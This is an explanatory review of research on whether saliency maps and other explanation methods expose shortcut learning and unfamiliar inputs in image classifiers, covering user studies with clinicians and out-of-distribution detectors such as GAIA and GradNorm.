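Anyone who knows dogs can see that a model is wrong when it labels a poodle a beagle, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know little about. The maps would therefore matter more to the doctor with the four-year-old's X-ray if the diagnosis is uncertain. The study had no group that saw only the labels, so it can't show whether the maps added anything.

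### Hospital tags that the model ignored

A follow-up study two years later, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), measured how often maps give false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They created a shortcut by adding a hospital's tag to the images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on the tag if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

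The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The researchers used SSIM to measure how closely the actual maps resembled this ideal. They then gave tagged images to the normal networks, to which the tag was presumably both new and irrelevant, and compared the resulting maps with the same ideal.

| Images and method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
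| Hand X-rays, plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays, plain gradients | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the X-rays, the maps were modestly closer to the ideal when the network really used the tag. On the dog photographs the difference vanished, and with plain gradients it was slightly reversed. A user who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound network relied on it. Together with the watermark results, this suggests that a highlighted foreign object is weak evidence about how the network uses it.

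The opposite error also occurred when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag. The methods did poorly at revealing that the network relied on the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Blur is hard to find on a map because it has no outline and covers much of the image. A small child's proportions may be just as hard to find for the same reason.

The follow-up study also included 200 participants and a control group that saw only predictions. Among participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of a model that relied on a shortcut was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using a concept-based method, which tests the influence of a concept named in advance, rejected the model.

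### Camera traps and city growth

The experiments described so far added an object to an image or swapped one dataset for another. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied a more natural shift using Terra Incognita, a collection of about 11,000 wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at four locations. They trained networks on photographs from three locations and tested them on the fourth, where the animals belonged to the same ten classes but the background, lighting and viewpoint were different.

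Li and colleagues evaluated the Grad-CAM maps with an insertion test. The test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in order of importance, while recording the model's output for the correct class. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output rises early and the area under the curve is large. They scaled the final output to 1 so that they could compare networks.

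With ordinary training, the average score was 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on new ones. Training methods designed to cope with new conditions did not prevent the drop. The score fell from 0.742 to 0.597 with a method that prioritizes the location with the worst results, and from 0.612 to 0.520 with one designed to find cues that have a stable relation to the label. In some of the new photographs, the maps highlighted tree branches even though the model identified the animal correctly.

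Those examples matter because accuracy at the new locations was only 46%. Many of the maps therefore belonged to wrong predictions, and the lower average may partly reflect the errors. But the scores didn't simply follow accuracy from one location to another:

| New location | Insertion score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.517 | 49.8% |
| 38 | 0.644 | 42.1% |
| 43 | 0.614 | 56.9% |
| 46 | 0.560 | 35.7% |

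The location with the lowest explanation score had the second-highest accuracy. Four locations are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support treating a low score as a sign of a wrong prediction. Computing the score also requires the correct class, which a user with a new photograph doesn't know.

Li and colleagues found a larger change in a model that predicts how much of each patch of land is urban. They divided the world into nine regions, trained on eight and tested on the ninth. To judge the gradient explanations, they compared the importance of each feature with its importance in models that experts had verified. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two sets of importances point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.535 on familiar regions and −0.113 on new ones, but the average conceals very different outcomes:

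| New region | Agreement with expert-verified models | Average prediction error (percentage points of land) |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| East Asia | 0.779 | 0.146 |
| Europe | 0.100 | 0.243 |
| Russia | −0.856 | 0.008 |

Russia had the worst explanations and the smallest errors. The errors may be small because so much of Russia's land is empty that almost any sensible model would predict it well. Still, someone who used the explanations to decide where to trust the model would have rejected it in Russia and accepted it in East Asia, where its errors were about 18 times larger.

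### Worse explanations or lower confidence?

Insertion tests are harder to interpret when researchers don't rescale the output. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) tested methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few image regions, one at a time. The familiar data was CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The unfamiliar images came from NABirds (555 bird species), 50 CIFAR-100 classes of everyday objects, and CUB photographs with noise and distortions.

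They combined the insertion test with a deletion test, in which a low score is better because removing the most important regions first should make the probability fall quickly. One existing method gave these results:

| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, familiar | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.523 | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 0.311 | 0.026 |
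| CUB with noise and distortions | 0.368 | 0.018 |

The insertion scores fell on all the unfamiliar images, by more than half for the CIFAR-100 objects. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a loss of reliability. But the deletion scores also fell, and a lower deletion score is supposed to indicate a better explanation.

Lower confidence could produce both changes. Suppose the model's probabilities on NABirds were 30% lower at every step of both tests, while the explanation ranked the regions as well as before. Both scores would fall by 30%, to about 0.51 for insertion and 0.019 for deletion. The actual scores were 0.523 and 0.017, so the NABirds result is compatible with explanations of unchanged quality.

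That account fits the CIFAR-100 objects less well, since their deletion score hardly changed while their insertion score fell sharply. It isn't obvious what a good explanation would be for these pictures, because no part of a sweet pepper is the right evidence for a species of bird.

Gupta and colleagues also tested object detection, using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, as the familiar data. An existing method's insertion score fell from 0.351 on COCO to 0.086 on CIFAR-100 and 0.044 on distorted COCO images. They report drops of up to 40%, but these scores fell by 76% and 87%.

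Their remedy adds small random changes to the network's weights and measures how strongly the output responds at each layer. It then compares these responses with those for the training data, which the original explanation did not do, and favours regions where they look typical. On NABirds, this raised the insertion score from 0.523 to 0.556. The score on familiar birds also rose slightly, so most of the gap between the two remained.

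### Changes in the model and changes in the method

When the explanation of an unfamiliar input looks unusual, the model may be using different evidence, or the explanation method may be reacting to something that didn't affect the prediction. Clark and colleagues produced a clear case of the second kind by reversing the usual colour code of their photographs, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. New networks trained on these photographs had almost the same AUC values. But three of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area in a clean photograph, at least for networks trained with watermarks.

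A model with one pixel shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is $f(x) = 2x$ and a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives it

$$2 \times (0.9 - 0) = 1.8$$

After the swap, the pixel's value is 0.1, and a model that gives the same outputs is $g(x) = 2 - 2x$. The attribution is now

$$-2 \times (0.1 - 0) = -0.2$$

Both models output 1.8 for this pixel, but the absolute attribution is nine times smaller for the second model. This is because a baseline of 0 means black in the first model and white in the second, and a bright pixel is close to white.

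Researchers can measure this kind of variation by keeping the model and the input fixed. *TriGuard* (2025) computes two Integrated Gradients maps of the same image, $a^{(1)}$ with a black baseline and $a^{(2)}$ with a blurred copy of the image, and takes the distance between them:

$$\text{drift} = \big\|a^{(1)} - a^{(2)}\big\|_2$$

Any drift in the attributions comes from the choice of baseline, since nothing else changes. Some drift is unavoidable because the attributions' total depends on the baseline. If a map changes no more between a familiar and an unfamiliar image than between two reasonable baselines, the change is little evidence about the model.

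That comparison works best with pairs of images that differ in one known respect, such as Clark and colleagues' photographs with and without a watermark. Two ordinary photographs have different maps because their contents are in different places. No matched pair is available for the four-year-old's X-ray, since there is no adult version of it.

The camera-trap study offers some evidence that what the model used really changed. At one new location, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP also highlighted branches and ground, so the pattern was not specific to Grad-CAM. Li and colleagues then trained the network on blended pairs of photographs of the same animal from different locations, and penalised it if the map of the blend differed from the blend of the two photographs' maps. A second penalty discouraged maps that spread importance over the whole image. Accuracy at new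 locations rose from 46% to 53% and the insertion score from 0.584 to 0.644. Both gains would be expected if the network had relied on the background before and now relied on it less.

Better maps and better predictions were only loosely related, though. Another training method that encourages consistent maps reached 48% accuracy, slightly above ordinary training, with an insertion score of only 0.298. A more direct check would be to cover the branches in a photograph and see whether the score for the animal changes, although the covered photograph may itself be unlike the training data.

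Even a real change in how the model uses evidence doesn't necessarily mean that an input is unfamiliar. In the small ReLU network described earlier, the gradient changed between two inputs inside the training range but stayed the same far outside it. Changes in explanations across many inputs may be more informative than a change in one map, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses them to look for shift in tabular data. That approach can't detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, so it would miss a case like the inked mole.

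## What people conclude from the explanations they are shown

An explanation that contains a warning sign helps only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. In the best-known user studies, explanations helped people recognise bad models, but those models had flaws that people could see and name. Results are much more mixed for unfamiliar cases and for clinicians.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

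Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

They then tested whether 27 graduate students, all with at least one graduate course in machine learning, would notice the problem. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier had mislabeled two of them, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions after seeing the photographs with LIME explanations. Three evaluators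 judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students also became much more certain that snow was the deciding feature. Before seeing the explanations, they had all offered other guesses as well. However, no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The classifier's two mistakes were also evidence that it relied on snow, and 17 students already distrusted it before seeing any explanation. A doctor reading a single X-ray does not have two mistakes to compare.

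### Choosing the better of two models

The LIME paper also reports an experiment with people who had no expertise in machine learning. They compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words from the data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
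| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The wrong classifier had the higher test accuracy. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the two classifiers from explanations shown side by side. Each worker looked at six messages, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment with 100 people each. Workers were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best when LIME supplied the explanations and an algorithm selected a varied set of messages.

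Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words for deletion. After three rounds of marking and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers didn't know existed. Each round took a worker under four minutes. The workers also largely agreed on what to remove. With the varied messages, they marked about 200 words on average, and 174 of those were each marked by at least half of the workers.

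Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare the reliability of two image networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers had to judge by the explanation maps. Ratings ranged from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable), with 0 meaning equally reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps.

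The workers therefore tended to prefer the better network. But both kinds of map later failed the randomisation test, so the workers may have been responding to differences in the networks' designs rather than in what the networks had learned. The experiment also included only correct answers, so it couldn't show whether a map helps people recognise a wrong one.

### Why spotting snow is easier than spotting extrapolation

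In both LIME studies, the flaw was a visible cue that recurred across the examples and that people already knew was irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues gave simulated users similar knowledge by randomly marking a quarter of the features in product reviews as untrustworthy and assuming that the users could recognise them. LIME was better than the other methods at identifying the predictions that depended on these features, but real users would first have to know which features to distrust.

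An unfamiliar input may contain no such cue. In the four-year-old's X-ray, no part of the image shows that the training data included no children. If the map agrees with the doctor's medical knowledge, it could even make an unsupported answer more convincing.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could find a shortcut without knowing what to look for. The 200 participants in their 2022 study, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). The full set of median ratings, with and without a warning about possible shortcuts, allows a comparison between sound and faulty models:

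| Explanation | No warning: sound model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: sound model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept-based | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With SmoothGrad maps, people rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. That is some evidence that the maps helped, but a rating of 3 is only neutral.

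To check for a suspected visible shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining an input that contains it, for the class it favours. This is useful only to someone who already suspects a particular shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different methods do this. A good score could show that a method's explanations contain the necessary information, but a person might still fail to notice it.

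### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested people on unfamiliar cases. The three tasks were to predict whether a defendant would violate the terms of release before trial, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to identify a person's profession from a short online biography.

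The researchers trained linear models on only part of each dataset. For the pretrial task, the model trained on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar. The cut-off for the reoffending task was 26. For the profession task, the unfamiliar cases were biographies under 281 characters. The table compares the accuracy of people who had no help with that of the models:

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
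|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six conditions. Some saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted. Others could also change a feature, such as the defendant's age, and see how the prediction changed. Some practised with explanations, then judged the cases without help, and a control group had no help at any stage. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

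In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for the unfamiliar defendants. This happened in all six conditions, including the control group, whose participants never saw the predictions and were counted as agreeing when their own guesses matched the model's. Explanations therefore weren't needed to produce the difference. In the profession task, none of the groups that received explanations agreed less with wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases.

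Showing people the prediction and highlights during the task made them more likely to agree with wrong predictions. For short biographies, all three groups that saw the predictions and highlights agreed with wrong predictions more often than the three groups that didn't. The two always appeared together, so the highlights may not be the cause. Interactive explanations were no better than static ones at preventing this, though people in both criminal-justice tasks were more likely to call the interactive ones useful.

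In a smaller study, in which 15 people thought aloud, participants tended to reject predictions when the explanation contradicted their intuition. One was puzzled that a violent offence counted as evidence that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious consequences may be more careful, so the pattern could be real. This suggests that an odd explanation can make people reject a sound prediction about a familiar case.

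### When a model fails on a new hospital's images

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Their AI system was trained to detect abnormalities in X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. It did well on test images from its original dataset, but was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations the researchers selected from an Australian hospital.

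Each participant received three of these examinations. They first judged the images without help, then saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally saw the system's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The table shows how often they were right at each stage:

| Participants and system's diagnosis | No help | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, system right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
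| All, system wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Students, system wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, system wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmaps gave no overall benefit when the system was right, and participants' accuracy fell slightly when it was wrong. The system was wrong about only nine examinations, too few to establish that fall. The evidence of harm is stronger for examinations that showed an injury or disease. On these, accuracy fell significantly after participants saw the heatmaps, from about 66% to 58%, then rose to 72% once they saw the diagnosis.

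Participants' trust in the system also fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups during the study. They became more sceptical in general, but this didn't make them better at spotting the system's mistakes. The conditions were far from clinical practice, since 43% of participants used a mobile phone. Rainey and colleagues didn't include images from the original dataset, so the study can't show whether heatmaps are more misleading when images come from a new hospital.

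### Do heatmaps help clinicians resist wrong advice?

A wrong suggestion can strongly influence even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers' ratings were correct 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. To prevent such errors, an explanation would have to give radiologists a reason to reject the wrong suggestion.

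Some studies report benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images and improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. They always read the images without heatmaps first, so familiarity with the images may have contributed. The heatmaps missed or barely marked only three to five lesions, so the study tested help from a model that was working well. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice with local explanations than with global ones based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence.

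*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a study that varied whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Explanations improved overall performance, which combined accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. But the review lists this study among those that found over-reliance or related biases. The combined score can improve even when people fail to reject wrong advice, if they accept enough additional right advice.

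The most detailed survey of this research is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026). They found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, with a median of only ten clinicians each. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of these, did harm in two, had no effect in one and gave mixed results in one.

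The larger studies in the survey are less encouraging about heatmaps. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further improvement, and 31% of the decisions they changed because of the maps got worse. In an emergency department, 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing predictions with Grad-CAM maps. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps failed to reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though those heatmaps were designed by hand. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

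Explanations can also fail to expose a systematic error. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The biased predictions alone may account for the drop, so it doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy further.

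In Ud Din and colleagues' survey, the two studies that found less over-reliance both used explanations that encourage comparison. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar cases. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, but comparison could plausibly help, because a doctor who has to compare alternatives may notice a poor match that a single heatmap would not reveal.

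Greater trust is a particular concern when explanations are weakest on difficult cases. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM maps in 86.7% of evaluations. But the maps were weak on staining artefacts, overlapping cells and complex types of immature cell, where human oversight matters most. Experience may offer some protection against misplaced trust. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which explanations of skin diagnoses made lay people more likely to accept AI advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

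### More agreement is not better judgment

Explanations can improve average performance without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a user study of AI advice based on several types of data, written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

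How much this helps depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is $p$, people follow right advice at a rate $a$ and correct wrong advice at a rate $c$, their overall accuracy is

$$pa + (1-p)c$$

The table applies the study's rates to three hypothetical levels of AI accuracy:

| AI accuracy | People without explanations | People with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.9% | 70.9% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 56.2% |
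| 30% | 49.0% | 48.8% |

The benefit shrinks as the AI gets worse and disappears at an accuracy of about 33%. This assumes that people's rates stay the same on unfamiliar inputs, which the study did not test. If the rates do stay the same, a hospital that measured the benefit on ordinary adult patients would overestimate it for children.

In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, the researcher Jessica Hullman explains that counting how often people accept wrong advice includes decisions that were sensible given what the person knew. Someone may correctly judge that the AI is more likely to be right than they are, follow it, and turn out to be wrong. Most researchers would call this over-reliance. If the pneumonia classifier classifies 90% of adults correctly and the doctor 80%, the doctor can reasonably follow it for adults even though it will sometimes be wrong. Its accuracy may be much lower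 for the four-year-old, and the doctor needs to know that before deciding how far to rely on it.

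## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, with and without attribution signals

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike the training data each input is, and flags inputs whose score passes a threshold. The doctor with the four-year-old's X-ray would see whether the detector flagged the image, instead of having to infer from a heatmap whether it was unfamiliar. Most detectors compute the score from the classifier's outputs or internal features. A few use the same gradients as Grad-CAM, and one of these produced very large gains in its first tests.

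### How researchers score a detector

Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass at that setting, so lower is better. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. AUROC is the AUC used earlier for the X-ray classifiers, and here it measures how well a detector separates OOD inputs from familiar ones across all thresholds.

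A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. In a test reported in *GAIA* (2023), a simple detector based on softmax confidence had an AUROC of 89% but accepted 51% of the OOD images as in-distribution.

Suppose a hospital has a classifier trained only on adults, and it runs a detector on 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which are of children. At the usual threshold, the detector flags 5% of the 9,900 adults, or 495 people. If its FPR95 is 50%, it also flags 50 of the children and misses the other 50, so only about 9% of its warnings concern a child. Lowering the FPR95 to 10% would raise that share to about 15%.

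The results also depend on which OOD inputs the researchers choose. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, point out that no detector is best for every kind of OOD data. Definitions of OOD also vary. In their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define OOD inputs as those that belong to none of the training classes. A child's X-ray showing pneumonia would not count, because pneumonia is one of those classes. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a broader definition that covers both new classes (semantic shift) and new kinds of input from the same classes (covariate shift), such as the child's X-ray. Many standard tests use photographs of things entirely different from the training classes, so good results there may not carry over to children's X-rays.

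### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest detector uses the highest softmax probability and flags inputs for which it is low. This fails when the network is confident about something unfamiliar, as ReLU networks can be far from their training data. The energy score uses the raw class scores instead:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_c \exp S_c$$

The energy score separates the two sets of dog, cat and horse scores that softmax turns into identical probabilities. It is 4.2 for 4, 2 and 1 but −0.8 for −1, −3 and −4, so a detector could flag the second image if familiar images usually have energy scores around 4.

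Other detectors compare the input with the training data in the network's feature space. The Mahalanobis method computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and measures the distance from the input's features $h$ to the nearest average:

$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within classes. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A shift of 5 in the first feature adds a distance of 5, but the same shift in the second adds only 0.5. A change therefore counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot.

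A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from an input to the closest training examples, or to the $k$-th closest. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, but the developer has to store features from the training set. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, this kind of distance predicted errors better than hull membership did.

Disagreement within an ensemble can also signal an unfamiliar input. The developer trains several networks from different random starting parameters and averages their probabilities. The networks should agree where the training data constrain them and may diverge elsewhere. If three of five networks give pneumonia a probability of 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average is 59%, although every network is confident. Training and running five networks takes more compute than using one, and all five may make the same mistake.

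### How GAIA uses Grad-CAM's gradients

The strongest case for attributions comes from *GAIA*. Its starting point is that gradient-based heatmaps tend to pick out the object in a familiar image but become messy when the image shows something outside the training classes. The method does not score the heatmap, however. It works on the gradients from which such maps are made, in four steps:

1. Run the network on the image.
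2. Use backpropagation to find how the output responds to every cell of the feature maps in several layers.
3. Reduce each feature map's gradients to one number that measures abnormality.
4. Square these numbers, add them up and take the square root. A high result indicates an OOD input.

The two versions of GAIA differ in the third step. GAIA-Z counts the cells whose gradient is not zero. For feature map $k$ with $Z$ cells, and the score $S_c$ of the predicted class, the abnormality is

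$$\epsilon_k = \frac{1}{Z}\ \Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

In the networks that the paper examined, familiar images produced many zero gradients and OOD images far fewer.

For example, with three feature maps of four cells each, a familiar image with non-zero gradients in one, one and two cells has abnormalities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a final score of 0.61. An OOD image with non-zero gradients in three, four and three cells has abnormalities of 0.75, 1 and 0.75, and a final score of 1.46.

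GAIA-A uses the average gradient of each feature map, the quantity that Grad-CAM uses as a weight. OOD images tend to produce more extreme averages. Instead of the predicted class alone, GAIA-A adds up the log-probabilities of all classes. It then splits the gradient into an inner part, from the feature map to the last layer, and an output part, from the last layer to the probabilities:

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\big|\text{average inner gradient of map } k\big|}{\sqrt{\big|\text{average output gradient}\big|}}$$

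Neither version needs training data or OOD examples to compute the score, but a developer would still need familiar images to set the threshold.

The table gives the average FPR95 that *GAIA* reports. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The OOD images included house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and textures.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.6% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
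| Energy | 39.8% | 83.3% | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 29.0% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.2% | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| GradNorm | 64.3% | 86.3% | 54.7% |
| ReAct | 26.8% | 74.5% | 57.7% |
| ASH | 26.4% | 80.7% | 32.2% |
| GAIA-A | 12.7% | 69.0% | 37.4% |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3% | 29.1% | 52.9% |

GradNorm also uses gradients, while ReAct and ASH adjust unusual feature values before computing a score. GAIA-Z lowered the FPR95 by 23.10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 45.41 on CIFAR-100, compared with the best earlier method on each. On ImageNet, GAIA-A did better than GAIA-Z, but ASH did better than both. According to the paper, ASH depends heavily on its settings, whereas GAIA has none to tune.

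GAIA-Z does worse on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, which the averages don't show. For the CIFAR-100 network in the table, it let through 16% of the house numbers but 64% of the images from TinyImageNet, which are small photographs of objects and animals. With a second network, it let through 87% of the TinyImageNet images, while softmax confidence let through 77%. This weakness could matter when a model trained on adult X-rays is given a child's, because those images are much more alike than a house number and a photograph of an animal.

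The results also don't show that a person could detect OOD images from Grad-CAM heatmaps. GAIA's score summarizes many feature maps, usually from several layers, while the heatmap comes from one layer. In a ResNet, the head only averages the last feature maps and applies fixed weights, so the gradients there are the same for every image assigned to a given class. The zeros that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images must come from earlier in the network, which the usual heatmap doesn't show.

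Tests on different parts of the network support this. With CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 50% when it used only the last of the network's four blocks of layers, and 28% when it used the last two.

### Whether the gradients are necessary

GradNorm, introduced by Huang, Geng and Li (2021) in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, uses gradients with respect to the network's parameters instead of its feature maps. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal, then calculates how strongly that distance responds to each weight in the last layer. The score is the sum of the absolute values of these gradients, and familiar images tend to score higher.

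Of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared on ImageNet, GradNorm had the lowest FPR95, at 54.7%. Energy was next, at 71.0%. But in *GAIA*'s CIFAR-10 results, GradNorm did worse than plain softmax confidence (64.3% against 50.6%). *GAIA* suggests that GradNorm does poorly with small networks and few classes.

GradNorm's score also has a simpler form. At the standard setting, it equals

$$\|h\|_1 \times \sum_{k=1}^{C} \Big|\frac{1}{C} - p_k\Big|$$

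where $h$ contains the features entering the last layer, $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The first factor measures the overall size of the features and the second measures confidence. For probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, the second factor is about 1.02, and it is 0 when all three classes are equally likely. A developer can compute both factors without calculating any gradients.

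In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that gradient-based methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not owe their success to gradients. They trained networks on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10 and used the other two datasets as OOD data, which gave six combinations. The average AUROC was 90.6% for GradNorm and 93.5% for its confidence factor alone. The best gradient-based score, the new ExGrad, reached 92.6%.

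These differences are small compared with the variation among the six combinations, so they are better evidence that gradients were unnecessary in these tests than that gradients did harm. The ranking may also change on larger tasks. *GAIA* reports an AUROC on ImageNet of only 69.4% for ExGrad, against 86.3% for GradNorm.

Part of the argument applies to GAIA-A. GAIA-A sums the log-probabilities of all classes, and the slope of that sum with respect to the score of class $k$ is $1 - C p_k$. The output part of its gradient can therefore be computed without backpropagation from the predicted probabilities and the head's fixed weights. On ImageNet, the output part alone had an FPR95 of 67.0%, the inner part alone had 56.7%, and the combination had 37.4%. The inner gradients therefore added information that the output part lacked, although a different measure of the features might have done the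 same. GAIA-Z's zeros arise partly where later ReLUs are off, so a count of inactive units might capture some of its signal.

### GAIA in later tests

Seleznova and colleagues retested GAIA on two publicly available networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100. One had trained only on CIFAR-100. The other was pretrained, meaning that it had first trained on a much larger general collection of photographs. The average FPR95 was as follows:

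| Detector | Trained only on CIFAR-100 | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 73.2% | 42.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.7% | 32.8% |
| GAIA-A | 62.6% | 69.8% |
| GAIA-Z | 51.3% | 78.7% |

GAIA-Z was the best of these detectors on the first network and the worst on the second. Even on the first, its FPR95 was well above the original 29.1%, although the OOD images were also different.

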